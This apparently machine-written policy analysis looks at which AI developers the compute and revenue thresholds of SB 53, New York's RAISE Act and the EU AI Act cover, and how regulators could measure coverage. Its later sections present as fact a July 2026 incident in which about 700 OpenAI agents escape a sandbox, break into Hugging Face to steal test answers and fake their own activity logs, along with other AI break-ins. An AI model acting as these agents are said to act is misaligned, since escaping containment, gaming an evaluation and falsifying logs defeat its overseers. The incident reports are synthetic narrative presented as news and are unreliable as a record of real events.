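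The EU goes furthest. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Commission could also add thresholds. It can revise the Annex XIII criteria in the same way, so a developer that learns to avoid one measure may face another. The Commission acknowledges that it must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original 10^25. Because a regulator may not use its power to revise a threshold, a legislature might do better to set a date by which the regulator must either change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it.

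Developers can fairly ask for some certainty, because they commit money to chips and staff long before a model is finished. But a surprise does limited harm under a disclosure duty. A developer wrongly brought into the tier might spend $1.5 million writing documents, while a mistake under a licensing law could stop it from releasing its product. That is a good reason to let a regulator adjust a disclosure threshold within bounds the legislature sets, such as a factor of ten in either direction, and to let only the legislature replace revenue with another trigger.

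New thresholds could apply only to training runs that begin at least six months after the announcement. Some developers would hurry to start a run before the deadline, but they could do so only once for each change. A definition of control does not need this delay for future deals, because companies can read it before they sign.

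## Checking how much AI development is covered

Anyone who can change a threshold needs to know which developers the current one leaves out, and why. They can find out with a coverage check, which requires a list of developers, a few facts about each, and a decision about which share to measure.

### Which share to measure

Suppose a country has 20 AI developers, and a disclosure duty covers the six that use 90% of all training compute. Those six and four of the other developers, ten in total, have models as capable as the ones the legislature was worried about when it passed the law.

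| Measure | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Training compute | 90 of every 100 operations | 90% |
| Capable developers | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The law covers 90% of training but misses 40% of the developers that matter, so its supporters and critics could both cite accurate figures.

The choice of measure also affects which reform looks better. Extending the duty to the ten developers with weaker models would raise the share of firms covered from 30% to 80%, but the share of capable developers covered would stay at 60%. Extending it to the remaining four capable developers would raise the share of firms covered only to 50%, but would cover all the capable ones.

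For a duty about catastrophic risk, the share of capable developers covered is usually the best guide, because a single developer can cause a disaster even if it uses little of the country's compute. It is also the hardest share to measure. If only two of the four uncovered developers were as capable as people thought, coverage would be 75% (six of eight). If two of the weaker developers had been underestimated, it would be 50% (six of twelve). Anyone checking coverage honestly would therefore report the range, here 50% to 75%.

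### Building the list

A search for developers missing from a regulator's register can start with public databases of models, capability rankings, sites where people download open models, and news of large investments in laboratories that have released nothing. The resulting list should also include companies that only adapt other developers' models.

The investigator then applies each trigger to each developer, answers yes, no or unknown, and records the best estimate with its range, date and source. Suppose the best outside estimate of a developer's largest training run is 8 × 10^25 operations, to within a factor of three. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. If the factor of three covers two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-three chance that the run passed the 10^26 threshold, which an answer of "no" would hide. If six developers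 are certainly above the threshold and three more each have a one-in-three chance, the expected number above it is seven.

Published counts of covered companies need the same care. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, but also that no current model meets the compute threshold. These claims cannot both be true, because a company without such a model is outside the law whatever its revenue. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, uses Epoch AI's data to count three models above the threshold in 2025. That is more plausible, since Epoch had already counted two in April of that year. But the explainer also gives the maximum fine as $10 million, which the legislature had cut to $1 million before passing the bill. An investigator should take the rules from the statute and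 use such summaries only for leads.

### Why a developer is outside

For each developer outside the tier, the investigator can work through five questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

1. Is the developer beyond the law's reach, for example because it has no business or users there? The cause is lack of jurisdiction.
2. Is it really above the thresholds but misreporting or hiding the figures? The cause is evasion.
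3. Did it change its plans to stay below a threshold? The cause is avoidance.
4. Would a developer this capable have been above the threshold when the legislature chose it? The cause is drift.
5. Did the legislature mean to leave out developers of this kind? The cause is exclusion by design.

An honest counting error fits none of these, and the regulator can correct it. When the evidence is inconclusive, the cause stays unknown. This will be common for avoidance, because developers' motives are rarely public.

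Applied to the four capable developers in the example, the questions might give these results.

| Developer | Finding | Cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $40 million in revenue | Its model is above the compute threshold, but the law exempts companies with low revenue | Design | Add a test based on research spending |
| Laboratory with an efficient training method | It needs a third of the compute that such a model took when the law passed | Drift | Lower the compute threshold or add a capability test |
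| Company with $495 million in revenue | It postpones $8 million of invoices every December | Avoidance | Make the tier slower to leave |
| Foreign laboratory | It has no business in the country, but people there download its model | Lack of jurisdiction | Test the published model, or seek an agreement with the other government |

Each of the four reduces coverage of capable developers by ten percentage points, but no single amendment would bring them all in. If an audit showed that the company that reported $495 million had earned $520 million and falsified its accounts, the cause would be evasion. The regulator would need better enforcement and could keep the threshold unchanged.

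### Who was covered in late 2026

The next table applies the first steps of the check to real developers. The state column refers to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the last two do not take effect until January. Few developers publish their training compute, so several entries are unknown.

| Group | Largest training run | Annual revenue | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
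| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Around 10^27 for the leading models, by outside estimates; exact figures unknown | Above $500 million, with affiliates | Upper tier, almost certainly for the leaders and probably for all five | Upper tier |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Unknown for their own models | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Upper tier if one of their own models passed 10^26 | Upper tier if one passed 10^25 |
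| New laboratories with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Little or none when last reported | Lower tier above 10^26, otherwise none | Upper tier if they market a model above 10^25 |
| Chinese open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | About 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2; unknown for the newest models | Above $500 million for Alibaba; unknown for DeepSeek and Moonshot | The two older models are outside; unknown for newer ones | The same, with a threshold of 10^25 |
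| Large companies that adapt someone else's model | Unknown, but usually far below 10^26 for their own part | Above $500 million | Probably outside | Provider duties only if the change is significant |

Revenue is easy to judge for the largest American developers. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each take in more than $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic take in billions. xAI belongs to the same group as the social network X, whose revenue counts under the affiliate rule. Compute is less certain, especially for Meta, because it may lag behind the leading developers, and estimates for their models would then be weak evidence about its own.

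The new laboratories are the clearest example of exclusion by design. A laboratory with almost no revenue has only the lighter duties under the state laws, however large its model. It does not have to send the state any summaries of risk from internal use, even though a laboratory with no product can only be using its models internally. Chilson's *More on SB 53* advises companies that rely on this exemption to plan as though it will shrink or disappear once politicians want it to.

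Chinese developers could fall outside the rules for several reasons. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the states' threshold. If models trained with so little compute can now do what the legislature feared from models above 10^26, they fall outside because of drift. Jurisdiction matters only for a model above the threshold. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as binding such a model's developer if people in those states can use the model. But a developer with revenue below $500 million would face no civil penalty, and the states would struggle to collect one from a larger company with no assets in the United States.

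Once a model's weights are published, any company can download the model and offer it to customers, and the state laws do not treat a company that only hosts or runs it as a frontier developer. A check that counts developers could therefore show high coverage even if most people used models from developers outside the law.

SB 53 leaves unclear whether companies that adapt other developers' models must count the original training run. If they must, a bank that lightly fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could become a large frontier developer. Chilson thinks such a company has no obligations. This is the more natural reading, because the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who trained the model, but the investigator should record the point as unsettled. Chilson also predicts that California will try to regulate these companies if adapting models becomes common.

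The state laws probably cover most frontier training compute in the United States but only a small share of the companies that develop or adapt models. Nobody can say with confidence what share of capable developers they cover until the newest Chinese models and the unreleased American ones have been through comparable tests.

### The first year of SB 53

California has no public list of covered developers, so there is no official count of how many have published the framework that SB 53 requires. Several of the largest had voluntary frameworks before the law. Anthropic published one written for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission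 Local. Her remark shows how little legislators could verify, but it is not evidence that the companies were breaking the law.

The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

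OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. That criticism is fair whatever the rule originally meant, because a developer that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour at release is hardly bound by its framework. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

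An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that a July hack by OpenAI's AI agents "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents found a flaw in an internal service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, Mission Local reports, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR.

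KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is strong for most kinds of incident, but the second is open to argument. The statute also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking. A regulator could therefore have argued that the exclusion did not apply and the faked logs were reportable, but it would also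 have had to show that they revealed the required increase in catastrophic risk.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. KQED cautions that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

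Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The number of incident reports is unknown. Developers and members of the public submit them confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state will start publishing anonymised totals in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

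The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and did not say whether it would do the monitoring if the amendment failed.

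The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November, is the fullest study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It leaves open which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events support that conclusion. Carnegie's views may have some practical influence, since one of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

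### New York's register and the EU's signatories

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published two days after the portal opened, found that the state had not named any registrants. The first names should appear on the state's public list around the time the Act takes effect.

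The list will be useful outside New York because a developer that registers accepts that it is above both thresholds, which California and Illinois also use. A company that is on an investigator's own list but not on New York's may be below a threshold, have no frontier model operating in the state, be late to register, or be evading the duty. The regulator could write to the company and ask why it hasn't registered. It can also impose the $1,000 daily penalty on a company that registers but files false information, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

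New York is also creating a team to enforce the Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced it on 17 November and was still hiring. The public will see little of what developers report about incidents. Bot Mutiny notes that the reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law and the office's yearly summaries won't begin until 2028.

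Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. By comparing the reports, states could find developers that reported an incident in one state but not in another.

The closest thing the EU has to a public list of covered developers is the list of companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission names 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and says that some signatories may not appear on the list immediately. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories in 2025 and noted that none were Chinese.

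The list of signatories is a poor measure of coverage. Meta refused to sign but has the same legal duties as a signatory, and must show in some other way that it meets them. Some signatories are small developers that have probably never trained a model near 10^25 operations. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports more than 180 signatories, but to a different code, which covers transparency for chatbots and AI-generated content.

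The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The same article reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

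### Covered is not the same as checked

OpenAI is in SB 53's upper tier, but the law did not require it to tell the state about the Hugging Face hack. The public knows about the incident mainly from the victim, OpenAI, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research to whom OpenAI gave access. The investigators could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

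DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and reported how many parameters it has, how much data it was trained on and how many chip-hours it used, although no American state law required it to. Outsiders can therefore calculate that model's compute quite accurately, while they can only estimate the compute of the leading American models. But they cannot tell from a model's compute whether it can help someone build a weapon.

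Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits that prediction, because the complaint came from a watchdog group reading published documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by truthfully writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

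Developers can also weaken a framework after publishing it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. The public learns about the change, but coverage stays at 100% even though the promises are weaker.

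AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to prescribe every test in a statute, but a weaker reason not to let someone verify the results, since outside evaluators can adapt their methods as quickly as developers can. Illinois will require audits from 2028. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, does not require independent audits, but Governor Newsom had signed bills relating to them by mid-September 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

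A coverage check should record what each covered developer publishes and who has tested its claims. Suppose a law covers six of ten capable developers. Five of the six publish the full framework the law requires, and two of those five let an outside evaluator test their claims. The law then covers 60% of capable developers, but only 50% of capable developers publish what it requires, and only 20% have had their claims tested.

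### A few large companies or many developers

One argument for concentrating on a few large companies is that regulators have limited staff. The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, enough to assign six to each of six developers but fewer than two to each of 20. The largest companies also do most of the training and tend to have the most powerful unreleased models. Narayan notes that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face hack were copies of an unreleased research model, so a law that covered only small developers and public models would have missed them.

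The counterargument is that capable models don't stay in a few companies for long. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American laboratories are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. But Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made a similar point to Mission Local, saying that countless open models are already available for anyone to download and manipulate, and that people do not fully understand the risks.

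Even if other developers are only months behind, disclosure by the leaders is still valuable as an early warning. Suppose open models match a dangerous ability eight months after a leading laboratory develops it. If the laboratory reports the ability at once, governments have eight months to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. If it uses the model internally for five months and reports only on release, they have three. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their risk assessments only when they deploy a model, and the earlier summaries on internal use go to the state in confidence. A law that targets a few companies would therefore be more useful if it covered models before release, as OpenAI proposed.

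However, an early warning does not show how the followers behave. A report from OpenAI does not show whether another developer tested its model before publishing the weights, or whether someone has since removed the safeguards. To find out, the regulator needs at least basic reports from the followers, or has to test their published models itself. Testing works even if the developer is abroad and ignores the law.

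Much of the disagreement is about whether models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability or only at the frontier. Suppose five covered companies have today's most capable models, and five uncovered developers have just reached the level those companies were at a year ago. Coverage of capable developers is 100% if only today's best models are dangerous, and 50% if last year's already were. The July hack makes it hard to dismiss the danger from last year's level of ability, because an open model that matches the agents involved in the hack next year will be able to attack the same kinds of systems. Better defences might make such a model less dangerous by then. Unless there is evidence that they have, a regulator should keep the capability standard fixed between checks and count every developer that has reached it.
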